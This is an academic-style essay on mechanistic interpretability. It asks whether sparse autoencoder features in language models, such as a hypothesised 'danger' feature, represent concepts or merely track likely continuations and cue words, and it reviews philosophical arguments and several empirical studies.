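Varied instances are different presentations of the same thing. Beckmann and Queloz say that the description "San Francisco's most famous landmark" should activate a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature should also reach its strongest activity only when the text refers to the bridge, or it might be a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. By this standard, the danger feature should be active for the hot oil, the holiday update and the loan, and inactive for text that is merely sad or tense. A feature that met this standard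 would not be a feature for the word "risk", but it could still be one for a group of contexts that lead to warnings, since those contexts can be just as varied.

Requiring several downstream uses is stricter than Harding's definition, which ties representation to a particular task. Yetman objects that a representation defined her way explains too little. A map of Toronto helps its owner get from any point in the city to any other, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Similarly, a variable for danger should help a model answer "Is this safe?", decide which step of a plan to change, and work out what might happen next in a story. A feature that only made *be careful* more likely would fail this test, however well its label fitted the examples.

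The "basketball" feature at the word "Jordan" is an example of presence without expression. The danger feature could be another. Suppose a user asks for a French translation of the recipe that leaves hot oil unattended. A faithful translation adds no warning, but if the model had detected the danger, the feature could still be active while it translated. That would count against the next-token version of the deflationary view. A defender of the continuation version could reply that the danger is still relevant to later text, because the user might ask about safety afterwards.

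Suppose the recipe says the hob is off and the oil is cold, but the feature is active anyway and the model warns of a fire. On the conceptual view, the feature misrepresents the kitchen. Under Harding's test, lowering the feature's activation should remove the pointless warning and leave the rest of the answer intact. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a test in the other direction, in which researchers insert information about a property into an input that lacks it and check that the model mistakes the input for one that has it. The faulty-code feature in Claude 3 Sonnet came close to passing such a test when it led the model to report a bug in a correct program.

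Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of the definition. If a map shows only the highways correctly, a driver who stays on them will do as well as with a perfect map, while someone who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. Mistakes in a representation and failures in behaviour can therefore each occur without the other, which is a good reason not to infer one from the other. Sometimes, though, a mistake does explain a failure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network in which one part represents whether two inputs are the same. On some inputs this part is wrong, which helps explain why the network outputs the wrong label.

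The error criterion is also worth keeping because what counts as an error depends on what the feature represents. Suppose a pan of oil in a thriller is about to catch fire and nobody warns of it. Activation of the feature is correct if it represents danger but an error if it represents an upcoming warning. Beckmann and Queloz discuss theories on which training settles what a feature represents, because it selects internal states for their effects and so gives them a function. But training selects for prediction, so a deflationary reader can say that this feature's function is to predict warnings. These theories explain how a feature can be wrong, but they don't settle whether this one represents danger or an upcoming warning.

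### Knowledge without a variable

The conceptual view assumes that there is a variable to find. The main objection is that a model might handle danger competently even if no part of it represents danger. The label "things that could go wrong" would then describe the model's behaviour rather than a variable it computes.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the same point about minds in his essay *Styles of Mental Representation*. He rejected the assumption that a system can act only on what it explicitly represents. He argued that some knowledge is tacit, meaning that it consists of complex dispositions to behave in certain ways and does not break down into stored rules or facts. Chess shows why some knowledge has to be tacit. A player probably pictures the board, but choosing a move on the pictured board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. If that choice needed another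 picture, the chain would never end, so at some point the player has to respond to the position in the right way without one.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is another example. Researchers can read some facts about the strength of a position from its network. But if AlphaZero prefers one move to another because a deep search gave better results on average, the reason belongs to the search as a whole and may not be stored anywhere. Language models don't have such a search built in, but the example shows that a system can make good decisions for reasons that no single variable represents.

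A language model that relied on many separate cues for danger would be a similar case. An SAE might still find a direction that is active whenever enough of the cues are present, but that direction would be a by-product of how the model processes the cues, and the model might make little use of it. Even if the model did use it, saying that the model recognises danger because its danger feature is active would not explain how the model activates the feature.

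SAEs can also misidentify the variables a model has. Suppose a model stores three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE with more features than it needs may learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, instead of the six that the model uses. Similarly, features for kitchen fires, failed updates and bad loans could be fragments of one variable for danger, or the model could have only the separate features and no general variable.

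### Replies to the objection

The objection seriously weakens the idea that features contain everything a model knows, and so any plan to guarantee safety by listing a model's features and checking each one. But a defender of the conceptual view can give up that idea and still hold that some features are variables. There is considerable evidence that some directions behave this way, and if the model represents danger with one of them, it does not matter that its knowledge of chess is tacit.

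Another reply is that geometry gives us reason to expect explicit variables in some layers. When a network has to decide between two outcomes, such as warning and not warning, it needs a boundary in the space of activations, and the direction perpendicular to a flat boundary separates the cases. When it also has to combine that information with other information, such as who is at risk and how soon, it helps to keep each piece in a separate direction. A layer that does both is therefore a likely place for a distinct direction for danger. This is a loose argument about what would work well, and only experiments can show whether trained models are arranged this way.

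A related suggestion is that models sort inputs into rough buckets by their surface features and retrieve a suitable output for each bucket. A translation program might put the unfamiliar word "kitty" in the same bucket as "kitten" because they share pairs of letters, and so output the French *chaton*. Yetman replies that the buckets are themselves learned representations. That seems right, but this bucket represents pairs of letters, not young cats. Likewise, a bucket of passages with enough danger cues could be a representation without being a concept of danger. So the reply supports representations in Yetman's neutral sense, which isn't enough to establish the conceptual view.

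A more conciliatory reply is that concepts are like the holes in a semiconductor. A hole is a missing electron, but physicists treat it as a particle to predict how a chip will behave. Similarly, "the model is keeping track of what could go wrong" might be a useful and accurate description of the model's behaviour even if no single component corresponds to it. Accepting this means conceding most of the objection, because it makes the concept a property of the whole model. If researchers removed the feature and the model still gave warnings, answered questions about safety and changed risky plans, the description might still be good, but the feature would not be the variable that made it true.

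## The compatibility view: predicting text well may require concepts

Suppose a model has to continue a news report about a road bridge. Inspectors have found cracks in two of the cables that hold up the deck, and the council has decided to keep the bridge open until spring. Later paragraphs might describe a ban on lorries, a collapse in a January storm, or an inquiry into who knew about the cracks. To give each of these a sensible probability, the model has to keep track of what could fail, what would make it worse and who could have prevented it. On the compatibility view, a summary of continuations detailed enough for this already includes the content of a concept of danger. The same feature can then both group contexts by what follows them and represent what could go wrong.

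*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) argues that a system that is very good at predicting the next token "necessarily has some sort of understanding". Its example is a geometry proof in which the name of a point is missing. Even the whole paragraph around the gap doesn't settle which point belongs there, so filling such gaps reliably requires following the proof. The argument depends on the system being very good at prediction, though, because a system can predict most tokens in most texts without doing anything as demanding as following a proof.

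### What "only prediction" leaves out

The compatibility view accepts that a feature groups contexts by their continuations, but holds that it may also represent a concept. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system lacks some mental capacity because a simpler, non-mental description of it is also true. For example, a piano can produce harmony even though it is a set of hammers striking strings. Likewise, the fact that a language model predicts tokens is no evidence that it lacks concepts, though this argument doesn't show that it has them. Millière and Buckner think that settling the question requires findings about the inner workings of trained models.

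In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that the reasoning that reduces a model to a next-token predictor would also reduce it to a device that multiplies numbers, a description nobody considers sufficient. They also argue that a product's function can change when its makers develop it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its manufacturer started to develop it as one. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its function is still to displace water because the company never reworked the formula for lubrication. Grzankowski and colleagues think an assistant model is more like Play-Doh, because its developers train it further to give good answers.

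If later training strengthened the danger feature because it improved the model's safety advice, the feature has acquired a function besides predicting warnings, the function that the deflationary view assigns it. If later training left the feature unchanged, it may still help the model give safety advice, but that is closer to a side use than a function. To find out which happened, researchers would have to compare the feature before and after that training.

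### Concepts defined by their relations

The compatibility view gets much of its philosophical support from conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's relations to other concepts make it the concept it is. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use this theory to answer Bender and Koller's octopus argument. Their example is the concept of a postage stamp. A stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. People have the concept without having considered all these cases, so it can't consist in a connection to a known set of objects. The stamps in these cases share a role: someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The equation $f = ma$ likewise relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them.

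Danger has a role of this kind too. A danger can cause harm, people try to avoid it, and it gives them a reason to warn others. These relations leave traces in text because its writers have the concept. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring such relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced those movements.

Their argument does not imply that every good predictor has concepts. They hold that conceptual roles consist of relations between a system's internal states, and that nobody can infer these from its training data or objective. They treat whether training on text produces such roles as an empirical question, and believe studies have answered it with a "promising, partial affirmative".

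The theory is also disputed. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* holds that words need intentions to mean anything, and it rejects conceptual roles as a substitute. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Features as points in a network of meanings

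In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) applies a related idea to SAE features. Holism about meaning is the view that an expression gets its meaning from its relations to many other expressions. Grindrod argues that in a language model, the relevant relation is similarity in meaning, which the model captures as closeness between vectors. SAE features seem to suggest instead that the meaning of "king" is assembled from parts such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*.

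Grindrod replies that being able to rebuild a vector from features doesn't make them parts of a meaning. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be interchangeable, and a stock of them could rebuild many words, but the columns are not components of what the words mean. Real features don't look much like components of meaning either. In a very small model, four features contribute noticeably at the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. The first, which accounts for most of the contribution, responds to forms of "grow". The others respond to words ending in "-ing", to words that lead to "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body.

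Grindrod therefore places features alongside words as points in the same network. This works only if the features are countable, because a network is made of separate points, but a continuous space always has another direction between any two. Grindrod answers that we shouldn't expect a direction halfway between a feature for salt and one for air conditioning to mean anything.

On this picture, the danger feature would get its content from neighbours such as risk, harm and caution, which the model would learn from how people use words in text. That fits the compatibility view. But danger and warning are probably near neighbours in any such network, and closeness is the same in both directions, so it doesn't capture the fact that a danger is a reason to give a warning but not the reverse. The network alone may therefore be unable to distinguish a feature for danger from one for upcoming warnings.

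### The limiting case

A text model affects the world only through the text it outputs, including commands to other programs. Suppose two contexts leave the model in different internal states. If the model would give any continuation a different probability after one context than after the other, the contexts count as different under the continuation version of the deflationary view. Otherwise, the internal difference never affects what the model writes. Output alone can therefore never reveal a concept that a complete summary of continuations leaves out.

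This includes the model's answers to questions. Let $q$ be the question "Is the bridge safe?" and $a$ an answer to it. After a context $c$, the probability of the answer once someone has asked is

$$P(a \mid c, q) = \frac{P(q, a \mid c)}{P(q \mid c)} .$$

If two contexts give every continuation the same probability, both terms on the right are the same for both contexts, so the answers to any question with a nonzero probability are also the same. This also holds for translations, plans and story endings. If the model answers differently after two contexts, they belong to different groups.

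*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules, such as board games. It proves that a model allows exactly the right sequences from every state if and only if it allows exactly the right next tokens after every sequence. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, any two states in the most compact description of such a world differ in which sequences of later moves they allow. Perfect next-token prediction in every context is therefore enough to recover the world's structure, as far as output can show it.

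Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, extend the argument to the model's activations. They assume that hidden concepts generate both the context $\mathbf{x}$ and the next token. If the model predicts correctly, if a context and its next token together almost determine the concepts, and if some further conditions hold, then its final vector is approximately

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \approx \mathbf{A}\,\big[\log p(\mathbf{c}_i \mid \mathbf{x})\big]_i + \mathbf{b},$$

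where each $\mathbf{c}_i$ is one combination of values for all the concepts, and $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are fixed. The vector that the model uses for prediction is thus a mixture of the log probabilities of the concepts. This is close to a mathematical statement of the compatibility view. But the theorem assumes from the start that concepts generate text, so it can't show that danger is one of them, and it covers only the final vector.

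In the limiting case, output can't refute the continuation version, but that version must then include every warning, answer and change of plan that the conceptual view predicts, so the two no longer conflict about behaviour. Proponents of the continuation version can still deny that a single variable inside the model carries the information and that several computations use it. They can also deny that the variable is about danger rather than text about danger, but that dispute is largely over what makes a state about anything.

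The argument holds almost by definition if the continuations are the model's own. If they are the ones people write, the deflationary view makes a claim that could be false, because a model might separate contexts that people continue the same way or merge contexts that they continue differently.

### Predicting well without tracking the situation

Real models predict text imperfectly, and a small prediction error can hide a large gap in what a model tracks. Suppose two reports about the bridge are equally common, one mentioning cracks and the other fresh paint, and the question "Is the bridge safe?" follows each report one time in a thousand. Suppose also that the answer is "no" 90 per cent of the time after the cracks and 10 per cent after the paint, and that the continuations don't differ in any other way.

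The two reports are then only 0.0008 apart by the distance measure used earlier for the medicines and the film, so almost any cut-off for "similar continuations" would put them in one group. A model that ignored the cracks and gave each answer a probability of one half would have an average prediction error only about 0.0005 bits higher per report, but it would answer questions about safety no better than chance. In real reports, cracks have many more consequences, so tracking them would reduce prediction error more, though this isn't true of every danger.

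Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A predictor that always gives every column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board. But on a board with 1,000 rows, it predicts a valid move in more than 99 per cent of states, because it makes errors only after a column fills up. Vafa and colleagues also found incoherent world models in trained networks that scored well on next-token tests.

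A defender of the compatibility view can reply that a better predictor would have to track the board. This is true, but the view is then a claim about an ideal predictor, and researchers have to measure how far it applies to an existing model. Theory doesn't help much yet. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) describes the reasons token prediction produces broadly useful representations as "incompletely understood".

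### The same output from different insides

Even if a model's output matched human text perfectly, the output alone would not show whether the model represents concepts. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up replies that a large team wrote in advance. Nothing in its table has to connect the replies about danger, for example, to one another. The machine behaves like an intelligent adult, but Millière and Buckner report a consensus among philosophers that it would not be intelligent.

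No real model could store such a table. Two papers address how much prediction restricts a network's internal arrangement. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a known result. If two models give identical next-token probabilities for every context, and their vectors are varied enough, a linear map turns the final vectors of one into those of the other. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends this to earlier layers, under conditions on how later layers transform their vectors.

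Nielsen and colleagues prove that the guarantee disappears when the predictions are only nearly identical. They construct a second model from a first by shuffling its token vectors and moving each context's vector so that it keeps its angle to its most likely token. Lengthening the token vectors in both models makes them increasingly certain of the same tokens, so their predictions converge. The context vectors don't change, and no linear map turns one model's into the other's. They also found large internal differences between image classifiers that performed about equally well, though wider networks were more alike in their synthetic experiments.

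In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compare two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which images evolve without a fixed target, and the other from ordinary training on the finished image. The evolved network has close to one mechanism for each regularity in the picture. The trained network splits related information into disconnected pieces and mixes them with unrelated ones.

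A language model could be fractured in the same way, with separate mechanisms for dangerous kitchens, risky software updates and bad loans, and still produce the same text as a model with a single danger variable. Kumar and colleagues suspect that such fracturing harms generalisation and later learning, and the title of a follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), reports an advantage for unified networks. Networks that draw one image are only a loose analogy for a language model, but they show that identical output can come from very different mechanisms. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that representations can look equivalent under observation but differ under intervention. Researchers therefore have to change something inside the model to tell them apart.

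### Questions for experiments

If the compatibility view is right, researchers can't decide between prediction and concepts in general, but they can still ask what a particular feature does. The most basic question is whether it distinguishes between situations described in similar words. "The oil is hot and nobody is watching it" differs by only a few letters from "The oil is not hot and somebody is watching it", while a French translation of the first sentence shares hardly any words with it. A feature that tracks the situation described should group the first sentence with its translation.

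If the feature does follow the situation, the next step is to test how far ahead it affects the text. It might only make *careful* and *however* more likely, or it might shape what the model writes several sentences later. A stricter test compares situations that call for the same next words but differ in some other way, because a next-token statistic would not be expected to differ between them.

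The number of uses a feature has also matters. Researchers can check whether the model still represents the feature's content while writing about something else, and whether replacing that content changes an answer, a plan and a translation in matching ways. A model with a separate mechanism for each task could fail the second check even if it passed every test of its output.

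## Does the feature follow meaning or wording?

To change the wording but keep the situation, researchers can translate "The oil is hot and nobody is watching it" into French, paraphrase it, or replace it with a photograph of a smoking pan. They can also keep some of the words but change the situation, by using "hot" and "nobody" in a passage about a museum. A feature that detects those words should be active on the museum passage, but one that tracks danger should not.

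### Trigger words in unrelated text

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features for reasoning follow the reasoning itself or its typical wording. Researchers usually find such features by looking for those that are more active on text with written-out reasoning than on other text. But written-out reasoning often uses words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so the same search could pick out a feature that only detects "wait".

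Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive when phrases common in reasoning appear in other text, and stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

To find candidates, they took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 of general web text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded the highest activity of every feature in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of the gap between two groups:

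$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s},$$

where the $\bar a$ are the average activities on the two sets of passages and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. They generally kept the 100 features with the largest $d$.

They did this in 22 configurations. Fourteen of them pair each of seven model layers with each of two reasoning datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and the other of questions on many subjects. Six of the layers come from two of Google's Gemma 3 models and one from a DeepSeek reasoning model. Six more configurations use Llama-3.1-8B and two older Gemma 2 models, and the last two repeat one of the Gemma 3 configurations with other ways of ranking the features.

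For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into 500 web passages. They did this in eight ways, including putting three tokens at the front of the passage, scattering them through it, and replacing random words with them. They also inserted common sequences of two or three tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually come before them. They compared the results with 500 unaltered passages, again using Cohen's $d$, and classified each feature by the method that had the largest effect.

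| Class | Effect of insertion | Share of candidates, 14 main configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d \geq 0.8$ | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | $0.5 \leq d < 0.8$ | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | $0.2 \leq d < 0.5$ | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | $d < 0.2$, or not statistically significant | 10–55% |

Between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidate features were at least weakly token-driven, except in two of the four Gemma 2 configurations, where 43 per cent were. In the Gemma 2 models, only 1 to 8 per cent of candidates showed a large effect.

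Inserted words can also produce a large $d$ while activating a feature less strongly than reasoning does. Ma and colleagues give the actual activities for one layer of the larger Gemma 3 model. Averaged over all the candidates, activity rose from 417 on ordinary passages to 550 after insertion, almost the 558 on reasoning. But a few very active features dominate that average. For the median feature, activity rose from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 on reasoning. This was one of the layers where insertion had the least effect, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

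### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to test the context-dependent features. They showed it the tokens and passages on which a feature was most active and asked it to guess the pattern. Gemini then wrote passages that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of the original passages that were meant to keep the reasoning. A passage without reasoning counted against the feature if it activated the feature at more than half the maximum level seen on the originals. A paraphrase counted against it if activity fell below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds for each feature and stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

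None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations was classified as a reasoning feature, and neither was any of the 117 tested in the additional models. Gemini's verdict was high-confidence for 236 of the 248.

One of these features was active on calculations done in parts, such as multiplying 63 by 4 and then by 100. Gemini's suggested explanation was that the feature detects words like "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text. The feature was indeed active on instructions for packing china that say to wrap the plates separately and cushion the cups individually. It was inactive on a paraphrase saying that shortcuts make large multiplications easier.

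These counterexamples show that "reasoning" is the wrong label for this feature. They are weaker evidence that it only detects words. Packing china in stages involves a plan, so a feature for plans with separate steps should be active on that text too. The paraphrase mentions shortcuts without working through a multiplication, so it arguably removed the reasoning as well as the original wording.

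### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might find cue words instead of reasoning. Suppose the activations on a reasoning passage are

$$\mathbf{x} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}.$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", which every reasoning passage shares. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ covers everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It is spread at random over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. Suppose also that the SAE already has a perfect direction for each of the $k$ components and only has to choose the strengths $z_i$, by minimising

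$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| ,$$

where the columns of $\mathbf{W}$ are those directions.

The best choice shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is one large component, so it keeps a strength of $a - \lambda/2$. The varied part consists of many small components, each typically about $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in size, and as $k$ grows nearly all of them fall below the threshold. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared size of what survives is at most

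$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

If $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cue and the varied part start out equally large, and the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75 whatever the value of $k$. If the varied part covers 16 directions, at most 48 per cent of its squared size remains. With 64 directions the limit is 5 per cent, and with 256 it is less than 0.01 per cent.

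The theorem compares one stable direction with many variable ones, not wording with meaning. It assumes the cue is the only thing the passages have in common. If a model had a single direction for reasoning, or for danger, the SAE would keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that a model spreads over many directions, but it is not evidence that models do this. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments because it describes an idealised SAE, not how a real one learns.

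A simpler explanation is that common words appear in SAEs' training data far more often than anything else. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) point out in *Tokenized SAEs* that some short sequences of tokens are over a million times more frequent in training text than others, so an SAE can reduce its error considerably by devoting features to the frequent ones. In a widely used SAE for GPT-2, they estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70 per cent mainly reconstruct common token pairs.

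They then gave the SAE a separate table with one vector for each token, so it no longer needed features for this purpose. Afterwards, fewer than 5 per cent of its features responded to any single token, and the features seemed more complex in a small check by hand. This is evidence from a small model, but it suggests that part of the bias towards words comes from the SAE rather than the language model.

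### Limits of the reasoning result

Ma and colleagues' selection method also favours features for style. Worked solutions differ from web text in vocabulary, tone and layout as well as in reasoning, and a feature that reflects any of these differences can reach the top 100. The two datasets also produced mostly different candidates, with only 11 to 32 of the top 100 shared in the Gemma 3 models. If the candidates represented reasoning in general, one would expect much more overlap.

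The tests are also strict, since three counterexamples of each sort are enough to reject a feature and a capable model has ten rounds to find them. Running the same procedure on features with uncontroversial labels, such as one for a famous bridge, would show how often it rejects good features.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that are supposed to represent only reasoning. A feature might still respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or many features might represent reasoning together though none does so alone. Their models are also fairly small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and most of their SAEs have 16,384 features, compared with up to 34 million in the work on Claude 3 Sonnet.

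The result may also not carry over to danger. A feature for reasoning would have to respond to how sentences support one another. Danger is more like a topic because it is part of what a text describes, and topics may be easier for a single feature to track.

### Features that respond across languages and to images

The best-known evidence that features follow meaning comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues reported that many of its features respond to the same concept in different languages, and in images as well as text. Some respond to both concrete and abstract instances of an idea. For example, one feature is active on code with a security flaw and on general discussion of security flaws.

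A trigger word cannot explain this, because a photograph contains no text tokens and a sentence and its translation may share none. The finding is also evidence against the next-token version of the deflationary view. The likely next tokens are mostly French after a French sentence and mostly English after its English translation. By the distance measure used earlier for the medicines and the film, the two contexts would be close to 1 apart, which is the maximum. So a feature that is active on both can't correspond to a group of contexts with similar next-token probabilities.

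The continuation version can account for this, but only with a broader notion of similarity. A French warning and an English one are different strings of tokens that are similar because they mean the same thing. If a defender counts them as similar for that reason, the deflationary view relies on sameness of meaning, which it was supposed to do without. But a defender can instead appeal to later questions, as with the bridge, since the likely answer to "Is the kitchen safe?" is the same after either passage. Images are easier to account for, because the text that follows a photograph of a bridge often resembles the text that follows a description of it.

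Templeton and colleagues also write of "many" features without giving a rate. Their finding shows that some features respond to the same subject across very different inputs, but it doesn't show how common such features are or how often they fail to respond when the subject appears.

### Misleading labels and missed cases

A label that fits a feature's strongest examples can still mislead about other inputs. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the main results of Templeton and colleagues with public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. They could find features and steer the model with them, but they also saw unexpected activations, such as a coffee feature activating on coffins. The words "coffee" and "coffin" share their first four letters but have no obvious connection in meaning. The researchers also had trouble telling apart features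 with similar themes.

How much the coffin case matters depends on how active the feature was. Anthropic's researchers warned in 2023 that a feature may respond to a mixture of unrelated things when its activity is low. If the coffee feature is only weakly active on coffins, "coffee" may still be a good description of what it responds to when strongly active. The case still shows why a label needs testing on inputs that resemble the examples only in spelling, because a label based only on passages about coffee would be unlikely to mention coffins.

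A feature can also fail in the opposite way, by staying inactive on text it should respond to. Tian and colleagues call a feature's ability to avoid this its sensitivity. To measure it, they showed a language model 15 passages on which a feature was active, without a label for the feature, and had the model write ten similar passages. They then calculated the share of the new passages on which the feature was active.

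They tried this on an SAE with a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. To rule out bad writing as the cause, they asked people to compare some of the passages that had failed to activate a feature with its real examples. The judges called 79 per cent of these passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of other real examples.

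These failures are a minority. About 94 per cent of the well-labelled features were active on more than half of the new passages, which is better than the results on reasoning might suggest. However, Tian and colleagues had to leave out 79 per cent of the features they sampled, because they were too rare or were no longer active when their examples were shortened. They acknowledge that this may have favoured simple features. A feature that needs several sentences of context, as one for danger might, is more likely to have been left out.

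A feature can fail to activate on a relevant text even when the model represents the concept. Sparsity can make a general feature for mathematics switch off on algebra because a more specific feature for algebra is already active. The danger feature could be inactive on a text about a kitchen for the same reason, if the SAE also had a feature for kitchen fires. Average sensitivity falls as SAEs get larger, and one possible cause is that larger SAEs have more of these specific features.

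### Autoencoders trained on longer passages

Most SAEs process one token at a time, which may be why so many of their features follow words. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) instead averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. They reason that much of the information in each token's activations concerns "where it is in the context and what comes next". That information changes from token to token and largely cancels out in the average, while the topic and tone of the turn remain.

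In one example from Der and colleagues, a chatbot gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The right answer is 88. An ordinary SAE found features for digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged SAE also found one labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The researchers picked this example by hand, and the label may be too specific. If chatbots usually get such puzzles wrong, the feature could be responding to the puzzles rather than to the wrong answers.

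A language model compared lists of features from different SAEs and judged how completely they described 2,000 turns. The turn-averaged features won 87.9 per cent of their comparisons. They were less useful for identifying a particular turn among ten candidates, with 73.9 per cent correct against 95.0 per cent for the best single-token method. One would expect this if averaging removes details of wording.

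Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) address the findings on reasoning in *Beyond Token Scale*. They point out that a text can backtrack, or abandon one plan for another, without using the word "wait", as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", and can use the word without backtracking, as in "Please wait by the entrance". They averaged activations from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained SAEs on the averages. They then chose one backtracking feature from each SAE and tested it on new passages with the cue words removed. The feature from the SAE trained on averages detected 66 per cent of these passages, while the features from two SAEs trained on single tokens detected under 5 per cent.

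In a random sample of 1,000 features from each SAE, 34.8 per cent of the averaged SAE's features represented a concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern explained, compared with 17.2 per cent for an ordinary SAE. The improvement is large, but about two-thirds of the averaged SAE's features still failed the test.

These results weaken one reading of the work by Ma and colleagues. If an SAE can recover backtracking without the cue words, the activations must carry that information, at least in this model. The failure to find it in single-token features is then partly due to the tool. But the researchers compute the average themselves, and no position in the model holds it, so a feature found in the average need not match any variable the model uses.

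Wang and colleagues also trained an SAE to take the average of one passage and predict the average of a neighbouring passage, before or after it. They then used each SAE's features to search 749 candidates for a passage that came from the same document as a given passage but shared few words with it. The right passage was among the top five 77.0 per cent of the time with the SAE trained on neighbouring passages and 64.1 per cent with the best single-token SAE. Training an SAE to predict nearby text made its features less dependent on wording, which suggests that tracking a subject and predicting the text around it overlap a great deal.

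### Does a well-fitting label show anything about the model?

A label may predict when a feature is active on new text, in any wording, even if the model has not learned the concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the usual methods to models that had learned nothing, and the metrics did not distinguish them from trained models.

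They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers. One version randomised everything, another kept the trained vectors for individual tokens, and a third used the model as it was before training. They trained SAEs on each version, had a language model label 100 features per SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing, the test in which a model judges whether a feature is active on marked tokens. In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The labels scored near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

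Heap and colleagues think this may happen because text already has the structure that SAEs look for. Any particular word is rare, and a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time. An SAE can find these patterns and a labelling model can name them, even though the network does not use them.

The same problem can arise in a network that works well. For example, a network might draw every giraffe using the same fifty geometric variables, such as the length of the neck and the angle of each leg. An SAE that can use only ten features at a time cannot give each variable its own feature without losing most of the drawing, so it may do better with features for common poses. One of these might be active whenever the neck is low and the front legs are apart. "Giraffe drinking" would be an excellent label for that feature, but the network uses only the geometry and has no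 variable for drinking.

Other comparisons of trained and random models have produced different results. Heap and colleagues report that in an earlier Anthropic study, label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and that another group found much more meaningful structure in a trained chess model than in a random one. In Heap and colleagues' own experiments, the gap between trained and random models was wider for small models than for large ones.

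Features in trained and random models differ in kind even when their labels score equally well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but not in random ones, where most features responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature that is active on hot oil, a software update and a loan to a friend would therefore be much more surprising in a random model than a feature for the word "risk". The evidence of learning is the variety of passages that a label covers, which the usual scores don't measure.

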